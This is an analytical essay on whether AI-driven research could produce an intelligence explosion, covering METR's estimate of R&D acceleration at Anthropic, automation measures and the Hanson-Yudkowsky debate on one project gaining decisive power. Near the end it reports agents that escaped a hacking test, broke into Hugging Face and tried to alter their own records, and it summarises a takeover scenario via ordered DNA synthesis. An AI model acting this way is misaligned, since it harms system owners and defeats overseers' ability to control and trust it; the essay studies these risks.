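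The other way is to keep improving an existing model. Further training after pretraining can take much less time, and so can work on the software that lets a model use tools or divide a job into steps. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis which found that, in particular domains, a single such innovation often helped as much as using more than five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using about 100 times. Ord notes that an AI system could redesign some of this software in seconds, but he expects such quick cycles of redesign to run out of improvements soon if the underlying model stays the same.

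### Weeks, months or years

A jump within weeks is the hardest to reconcile with these limits. A company can't currently train even one large new network in that time, so a system starting with ordinary ability would have to reach overwhelming power through further training, better surrounding software and more copies of itself. Those gains might be large, but nobody has shown that they can continue for long without a new underlying model. A jump within weeks would be more plausible late in an explosion, after AI had made training runs much shorter. By then the world would probably have had months of rapid progress as a warning, unless the company kept its results secret.

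An acceleration over one or two years fits the limits much better. Chan and colleagues' path to ten times today's pace takes about 17 months and nine doublings of software quality. With three-month rounds, there is time for five complete rounds, and each would have to improve software about three and a half times on average. The end would be hardest, because the last four doublings fall within about three months, so one round would have to improve software sixteenfold. To complete the whole path in six months, a company would need enough compute for the experiments, and either much shorter rounds or two rounds that each improved software more than twentyfold.

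Progress could be rapid for several years even if most of the sceptics' points are right. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could go up to ten times as fast without accelerating further. Ord points out that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-only progress each year.

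## What has been measured inside AI companies by late 2026

The growth models all depend on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and only frontier developers hold the records that could show it. The closest outside look at such records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concludes that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that are easy to grade. METR still finds such an acceleration surprising because, given diminishing returns, some input other than compute would probably have to grow unusually fast to produce it.

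### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They did not ask to try the models themselves. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member discussed a role at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

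The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Much of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's previous estimate, which excluded the newest models, was about 1.7. The unreleased models make it harder to believe that ability jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its usual pace. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

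### How far the estimate moves

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not METR's choice of which models to include. The result also depends on the distribution of task difficulty assumed in the index. Other assumptions give results anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well.

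| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure for all developers. METR suggests two reasons it is lower than Anthropic's. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. A third reason could be that METR saw unreleased models only at Anthropic, so the comparison may leave out other companies' newest and best systems.

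Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make any later pace look fast. If its normal pace was a quarter higher than its pace in those nineteen months, the 1.9 falls to about 1.5. There are also reasons to think the true figure is higher. METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, and says the index has sometimes understated how much more useful the models became. The benchmarks are also close to saturated, which makes differences between the newest models harder to measure.

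Most of the METR team accepted "about twice" as the best summary. The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic likely, but doesn't show whether it is modest or very large.

### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its usual rate, which helps explain only the usual pace of progress. The remaining possible causes are new staff, better methods found by people, and AI. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers disagree about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

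If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, it speeds up progress by less than the headline figure. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI supplies 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without it would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the total acceleration is 1.3 and 2.1 if it is 3.

Most of this help comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. But researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

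METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. This is some evidence against the view that extra research labour is almost useless without extra compute for experiments. But METR changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its current assessment. A company could also have enough compute for research at twice the old pace but not at ten times.

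### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. METR could say that something was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, but could not describe it fully. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a statement from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the decision. He accepted that the removals make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

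Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and criticised the redactions even though it says this could affect its future access to companies. These are good reasons to trust its honesty, but weaker reasons to trust the number, because METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine them.

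An earlier case shows how much a document's public version can leave out. In August, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, said this was more likely too high than too low, and added that a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. "Not yet twice" was a defensible description of 1.97, but readers could easily have taken it to mean something much lower.

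METR said that, overall, Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What the companies count themselves

Anthropic had already reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems. In internal tests reported by Tom's Hardware, Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. In another of these tests, each new model tries to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April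 2026. A computer can check such results, which gives AI an advantage on these tasks.

Code is only part of research, and in September Anthropic tried to measure the rest. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an automation index based on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

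By August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, worked at level 3 or above on more than 90% of it, and worked at level 5 on none of it. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the share Claude led in March at 1%, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts it at less than 1% in February. About 30,000 AI agents worked at any one time on the company's main internal platform.

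Part of the rise from 1% to 26% in five months may come from the way the scale works. Suppose people will let an AI lead a hundred tasks only once it is 90% reliable at them. If Claude's reliability rises from 88% to 91%, all hundred tasks move up a level at once, although Claude has improved by only three points. The share could also stall later if the remaining tasks need abilities that Claude is slower to gain. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated the company's figures and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks will follow the same curve as the first 26% did.

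The index also relies on Claude to grade Claude's work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records and sorted them into 542 groups at varying degrees of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistakes, so interviewing a random sample of the people who did the tasks would be a useful check.

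OpenAI published a similar account, *Research acceleration* (2026), on 6 September. The company said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

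Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff now get 3.1 workdays of agent effort for each eight-hour day a person works. In June the agents' total was still below the human total, so it more than tripled relative to human labour over the summer. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had more compute by then, so AI can't account for all of the increase. Agents rarely did any high-level planning.

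Agent effort measured in workdays includes time that produces nothing. In its November update, OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours had risen from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents were therefore still failing more than half of these tasks a month after the company had announced a system that could do some tasks lasting days. Both claims can be true if the longer tasks were unusually well defined, or if people could choose which ones to hand over. A company gains a lot from an assistant that fails half the time if mistakes are easy to spot, and much less if someone has to check every step.

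### Why code counts and staff estimates are weak evidence

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic merged eight times as much code per engineer per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. An AI can use fifty lines where a careful engineer would use ten, or write a tool that people would not have thought worth building. Code that passes its tests may still be poor. METR's *Notes* include a finding from March that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests.

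The number of lines of code may still be informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if a line is worth as much as it used to be, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. A simple version shows why research output rises much less than eightfold. Suppose coding accounts for a third of research and extra code can partly replace other work (an elasticity of substitution of 1). Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2. If each new line is worth only half as much as an old one, the multiplier is 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Kwa's colleagues disagree about the modelling, and the assumption most likely to be wrong is that a line of code is worth as much as before.

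Staff estimates are higher still. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive in October, up from about half that with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight.

One problem is that people judge their productivity by the work they do now. A researcher who runs ten experiments in the time one used to take may feel ten times as productive, but if nine of them are experiments nobody would have bothered with before, the company has gained much less. Another problem is that a person's own tasks are only part of what a new model requires, and the slower parts limit how quickly it can be developed.

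People are also bad at imagining how long their work would have taken without help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, taken literally, means the company would be as happy to keep AI as to give it up entirely in exchange for technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

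More careful surveys have also had problems. In May, METR reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing of the questions, and found that the company had counted a missing reply as a "no". Staff surveys are therefore weak evidence, both for Anthropic's reassuring conclusion and for the alarming one that the October polls support.

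### Research without an answer key

Almost all these measurements concern tasks that someone has already defined. An intelligence explosion also requires AI, or the people directing it, to decide what is worth trying. The evidence on how well AI does this is thinner and less favourable.

The "shadow evaluations" of August 2026 tested whole pieces of research. Researchers whose own papers were still unpublished judged two papers by Claude Opus 4.8 and rejected both. Unpublished research makes a good test because a model can't have learned the answer in training. But two papers are a tiny sample, and Anthropic has since produced stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5. The result shows that a very capable model could fail at open-ended research in the summer of 2026, but it is weak evidence of how often the newest models would fail.

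AI did much better in the same month on problems with a clear measure of success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues describe AI agents that worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. The agents could try a method, measure the fault and try again, so they did not need good initial judgement as long as experiments took little time and computing power.

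In TASTE, a test by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), a model reads two proposals for safety research and has to say which one experts rated higher, without running any experiments. On 92 such pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human judge and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and one scored below it.

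Newer models did no better on this test, which is striking because scores on most benchmarks rise together. The test had so few pairs that a real improvement of several points could have gone unnoticed, and the proposals concerned safety, where even experts often disagree. Still, the result suggests that skill at carrying out research does not automatically bring good judgement about it. Poor judgement would slow an intelligence explosion most where each trial is expensive, as with new architectures.

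Researchers had expected roughly this order of events. In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading AI researchers from frontier developers and universities. Most expected AI to improve first at coding and mathematics and later at AI development, gradually changing from an assistant into an autonomous developer. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at this work for themselves, and Anthropic's unreleased models fit that forecast.

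These were interviews with a small, selected group, so the numbers don't represent the field. The split between company and academic researchers is also hard to interpret. People inside the companies see more of the evidence but also work in places where confidence in rapid progress is normal, and many have money at stake.

### A single speed-up or a compounding one

METR's result is good evidence that the self-improvement loop works, since better AI has probably made the next AI arrive sooner. But it does not show that the loop could sustain itself. Suppose each month of progress from new staff, more compute and human ideas produces better AI, which adds another 0.4 months of progress, which adds another 0.16 months, and so on. The series

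1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …

adds up to about 1.67, which is what AI contributes if the pace has doubled and 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. A loop of strength 0.4 is far below the 1 that it would need to sustain itself. It is also weaker than the 0.6 that Cunningham and colleagues estimated, though stronger than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Naam's calculation implies. The true strength could be higher than 0.4, because a year may be too short for the later terms of the series to have arrived.

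Progress has also sped up a lot before for reasons other than AI doing research. When developers turned to reasoning models in 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index began to rise faster, then kept rising at the new, steady rate. A new method can therefore make progress permanently faster without making it keep accelerating. The acceleration since October 2025 could turn out the same way, with coding agents as the new method.

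Future scores should eventually distinguish the two cases, but not quickly. The table shows how many years of progress at the old pace would come from a pace that stays at twice the old one, and from a pace that starts there and doubles every year.

| Time from now | Pace stays doubled | Pace doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 8.7 |

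After six months the two differ by only a fifth of a year's progress, well within the uncertainty of METR's estimate. After a year the gap should be visible, if there are still benchmarks hard enough to measure it. Epoch AI has a suitable method. It fits eight curves to the record, from a straight line to ones that keep getting steeper, and tests how well they predict later scores. It also adjusts for the number of releases, because a company that releases the same improvements in smaller steps can appear to progress faster.

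Other signs could appear sooner. Compounding would be more likely if each new model raised research productivity by more than the last one did, or if the time between models of equal improvement kept shrinking. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October, a short interval, but training runs can overlap and some of the models may be existing ones trained further. Stronger evidence would be a pace that kept rising while headcount and compute grew no faster than before. A rising share of work at level 5, including choices about what to study, would show that human judgement was becoming less of a limit.

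None of this would show that one company was pulling ahead of the others. METR examined only Anthropic, and OpenAI's figures suggest that its researchers rely on AI in much the same way. If both companies progress twice as fast, the follower reaches the leader's present level in half the time.

The most direct test would be for a company to randomly assign half of its research teams the newest internal model and the other half a model from a year earlier, then compare how much each group improved training efficiency over two months. Repeating this with every new model would show whether the advantage was growing. The experiment would slow the company's progress somewhat, and competitors would want to see the results, so a company might well run it and publish nothing.

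## Whether one project could pull away from the rest of the world

Faster research at one company makes an explosion local only if other companies can't keep up. In 2013 Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't move further and further ahead of the others. If knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, the leader's advantage should compound. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by about 3%, because China could easily import what other countries had already worked out. Whether an AI company can pull away similarly depends on how quickly it makes discoveries compared with how quickly they reach its rivals.

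### Hanson's case that discoveries spread

In a post in his debate book with Yudkowsky, Hanson compared AI developers to firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He wrote that the best firm's lead grows if some firms have far more resources than others, if winning once helps a firm win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. The lead shrinks if firms need parts from each other, if information leaks, or if they share standards that make leaked information easier to use. Firms that own large shares in each other also have less reason to keep secrets. Hanson thought information had become much leakier over history, so he expected smaller leads in future.

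Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list but focused mostly on another, how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

Discoveries also spread because their owners sell them. Yudkowsky illustrated Hanson's view with the novelist Stephen King, who gains far more by selling a novel to hundreds of thousands of readers than by keeping it private. A secretive AI developer would give up that kind of income.

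By the end of the 2008 debate, Hanson thought the dispute came down to how much of an AI's ability comes from its architecture and how much from its "content", the many small features inside it. If content matters most, and developers share it and build to common standards, the whole industry could grow very quickly without any one project getting far ahead. To get far ahead, a lone project would need a rapid series of powerful insights into architecture. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold (2²⁰), but Hanson thought even this would be far too little.

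### Yudkowsky's case that they stay inside

Yudkowsky replied that an AI can use an improvement to its own code at once, while a rival with a different design first has to translate it. He pointed out that programmers in 2008 could download data for a new AI program but couldn't buy ready-made knowledge to plug into it. Even two AIs with identical code would find it hard to exchange what they had learned. If both saw an apple for the first time, each would form its own concept of an apple, and neither could read the other's.

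In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky adds that a lead of only seven days could be enough if the leading AI's abilities shoot up towards the end of its self-improvement. Those seven days could become a technological gap large enough for it to shut down its rivals or restrict their growth. He also gives an example he considers too extreme to be plausible, in which a simple trick gives whoever finds it superintelligence and molecular manufacturing within five seconds. No rival is likely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the discoverer has no reason to sell it, even for a billion dollars, because using it alone is worth far more.

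This is a good answer to Hanson's point about selling, but it applies only to discoveries that a company can exploit before anyone else can find them. A company that needs two years and billions of dollars of compute to exploit a discovery has to find the money, and its rivals have two years to catch up.

Yudkowsky leaned towards a local explosion mainly because he expected very high returns from self-improvement. But he accepted part of Hanson's case. Chess programs had improved faster once some programmers made their code public, which helped persuade him that a shared explosion was "not completely unthinkable". He also thought the two outcomes might be so evenly balanced that policy could decide which one happened.

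Hanson and Yudkowsky were each partly right. Hanson correctly expected common standards. The leading developers all train similar networks, so a method that works for one will often work for the others. But he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is close to what developers now do. Yudkowsky was right that learning again from data would usually be easier for a new system than taking over another system's knowledge.

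But relearning from data is also an easy way to catch up. A rival can train its own network by the leader's method instead of decoding the leader's network. The method may be short enough to write down in a few pages, or for an employee to remember after changing jobs. The rival also needs enough compute, and perhaps three months for a large training run. If it learns the method as soon as the leader discovers it, both can start training at the same time, but if it learns the method only when the leader's model is finished, it is a whole training run behind. A thief could skip the training, because a finished model is a set of files that will run on any suitable computers.

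### How close the developers are

The leading developers' models are now close in capability. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 had the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

Stanford HAI (2026), the institute behind the AI Index, reports an even smaller gap on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two models. In March 2026 Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. These scores work like chess ratings, so Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means people should prefer its model about 53% of the time. But people vote for the answers they like, and two models that are equally pleasant to talk to may differ much more in how well they do AI research.

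Other developers are several months behind. Some of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives longer lags for two more specialised abilities.

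| Models that are behind | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight models | general index | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model | cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight models | working out furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Chinese models, compared with American ones | general index | 7 months on average since 2023 (range 4 to 14) |

Four months may be too low even for the general index. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the leaders take nearly seven months to gain 8 points at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

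These lags mostly support Hanson's view. Companies that give their models away trail the leaders by about half a year, and no company has kept a large lead since 2024. But the lags also show that discoveries don't spread immediately, and a delay of a few months matters more if progress speeds up.

These comparisons all leave out unreleased models, such as the three that METR saw at Anthropic. Suppose a leader keeps its best model private for three months, while an open-weight developer publishes as soon as training ends. A public lag of four months then means a real lag of seven. If two companies keep their models private for equally long, the public lag between them roughly matches the real one. Unreleased models somewhat support Yudkowsky's side, especially in comparisons between a leader and open-weight developers. They would support it much more if one company found something so valuable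 that it stopped releasing models, and outsiders might not notice for months.

### Who has the compute

A company also needs compute to use a discovery, whether it made the discovery or copied it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute each of five frontier developers was using at the end of 2025, in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Compute (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
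|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's total compute had grown about 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of all the AI compute then in operation, and thinks the five developers together probably had less than half.

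A frontier developer is very different from the project in Hanson's 2014 argument, which had a tiny share of the world's resources and would have needed to be about a thousand times as productive as everyone else to match their innovation. By the same formula, a company with 10% to 15% of the world's AI effort needs to be only 6 to 9 times as productive. This makes a local explosion within AI much easier to imagine. But such a company is still small in the wider economy. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is less than a thousandth of world output.

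Other facts about compute favour Hanson. No developer is far ahead of all the others, and the estimates for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. Developers also depend on each other. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI calculates that five large cloud companies owned 71% of all AI compute at the end of 2025. If Anthropic seemed about to overpower everyone else, it would still rely on a competitor's computers. Google DeepMind is better placed because its parent company owns a huge number of chips.

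Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, yet Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. Companies can rent chips abroad, so 5% may understate what Chinese developers use. Even so, it would be hard to explain how they stay this close if methods didn't spread.

In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training and half to serve its around a billion users. If it isolated itself by cutting off all its customers, it could roughly double its research compute overnight, but it would lose income that helps pay for the chips. A company might do this for a few months if its investors thought it was about to win, but it probably couldn't for several years. Hanson's point about isolation is therefore a much weaker objection to a short explosion than to a long one.

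### What a four-month lead is worth

Suppose two companies have equal compute, make exactly the same progress and copy nothing from each other, but one is four months behind. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, as it has recently, the leader's software is always

2^(4/4.5) ≈ 1.9

times as good as the follower's. The leader can do with 100 chips what the follower needs about 190 to do. While the pace stays steady, the ratio doesn't change.

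Now suppose both companies move onto the accelerating path that Chan and colleagues calculated, with the follower starting four months after the leader. Each doubling on that path takes about 76% as long as the one before.

| Doublings the leader has completed | Months since the leader started | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 11 | 2.7 times |
| 5 | 14 | 4.6 times |
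| 7 | 16 | 9.4 times |
| 9 | 17 | 23 times |

The follower is four months behind throughout, but the leader's advantage grows because the leader completes more doublings in four months, from just under one at the start to about four and a half at the end.

A 23-fold advantage would let a company out-innovate the rest of the world, at least in AI software. If it had 10% of the world's AI compute, it would get more out of it than everyone else got from the other 90%, even if all of them were only four months behind. It would already have passed that point after seven doublings. So a frontier developer with an ordinary lead could satisfy Hanson's second premise, which looks impossible for a tiny project.

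The result is very sensitive to the length of the lag, though. Open-weight models are roughly four months behind, and the leader's closest rival is probably nearer than that. After nine doublings, the leader's advantage would be about 7.5 times with a two-month lag, 3.3 times with a one-month lag, and only 1.4 times with Yudkowsky's seven days. For a seven-day lead to give a 23-fold advantage, software would have to double about twenty times, and the last doubling would take less than a day. Yudkowsky's example is arithmetically possible, but only if the acceleration continues far beyond the point where today's training runs would hold it back.

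Leaks and shared tools shorten the lag. If the follower learned of every advance within a month and could use it immediately, it would never be more than a month behind, and the leader's advantage would be 3.3 times instead of 23. If the follower learned of each advance only when the leader's new model was ready, and then needed three months to train its own, the advantage would be about 14 times. A leak of early research results would therefore help a rival much more than the release of a finished product.

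More compute would also help a follower catch up. A follower that moved along the same path 30% faster than the leader would catch up as the leader completed its ninth doubling. OpenAI had nearly one and a half times as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, so if Anthropic were four months ahead, OpenAI might well catch up this way.

All of this assumes progress accelerates. If the returns to research effort are below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last once AI does all the research, and a four-month lead gives a smaller advantage over time.

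### From better AI to overwhelming power

Having software 23 times as good as everyone else's doesn't yet give a company power over them. It would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. He thought the first project to go through an intelligence explosion would probably gain one and could then form a "singleton", a single power with no serious rivals.

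A project would have to turn its lead into power before the others caught up. An explosion must eventually slow down as AI approaches physical limits. Once it does, a follower four months behind would reach the same level about four months later, unless the leader had stopped it. The leader would therefore have only a few months with AI far better than anyone else's. For comparison, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and didn't take over the world.

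Many kinds of power take longer than a few months to build. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems better than people at nearly everything might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, new materials need supply chains, and developers have to comply with regulation. Suppose a new weapon takes three years to develop, one to design it and two to test it and build factories. A perfect AI designer could save at most the first year. During the other two, the company would need cooperation from others, including its staff, the owners of its computers and the government of its country. Some of them would probably notice what it was doing, and rival states might attack or threaten it before the weapon was ready.

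Yudkowsky replies that a sufficiently intelligent AI wouldn't need factories of its own. In his 2013 scenario, an AI first buys or steals more computing power, then learns to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which do so within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. The laboratory staff don't know what they are helping to make.

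One step of this scenario happened in 2020, when DeepMind's program AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein structures. DeepMind published the method. Six years later nobody has molecular factories, so this step gave DeepMind much less power than the scenario suggests. A far more capable AI might do more with the same knowledge, but its designs could still fail in testing, and each failure would use up part of its few months.

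Yudkowsky also argues that people can't reliably put limits on what a more intelligent mind could do, because it would look for possibilities they haven't thought of. People in the eleventh century could not have predicted what technology would make possible in the twenty-first. This is a fair reason not to be certain that any particular obstacle would hold. But he acknowledges that if the argument can defeat every possible objection, it doesn't depend on the evidence.

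A project could more plausibly gain power quickly through software, because it can attack computers without waiting for factories. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on tests of their hacking skills. Instead they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got on to the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of what they had done. So AI systems can already get into other people's computers without the owners' cooperation. However, the incident did not stay secret, and taking control of a country would be much harder than taking some data.

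Defenders can also use AI, and in computer security they may be able to respond as fast as the attackers. Biology is more worrying, because a virus spreads by itself, whereas somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to people one at a time. So a project with a short lead might be able to threaten enormous harm without controlling much industry. The threat could give it a lot of influence, but it would still need people or machines to govern the places it had threatened.

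A state could do more with the same lead in AI than a company could, because it already has an army, factories and legal authority. It might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one; Chan and colleagues give cyberspace as an example. It could also automate government work, so that anyone trying to seize power would need fewer officials to agree. But a state with the best AI differs from the project Hanson had in mind in 2014, because it starts with a large share of the world's resources.

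The rest of humanity might lose influence even if no single project won. Yudkowsky expected that AIs could share improvements with each other much more easily than with people, whose brains can't take in new code. He compared humans in such a world to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. Hanson replied in their debate that AIs would still need property rights and courts to keep the peace among themselves, and that using force against humans would put these institutions at risk. That gives some protection to people who own property, but only if the AIs can't agree on new rules that leave people out.
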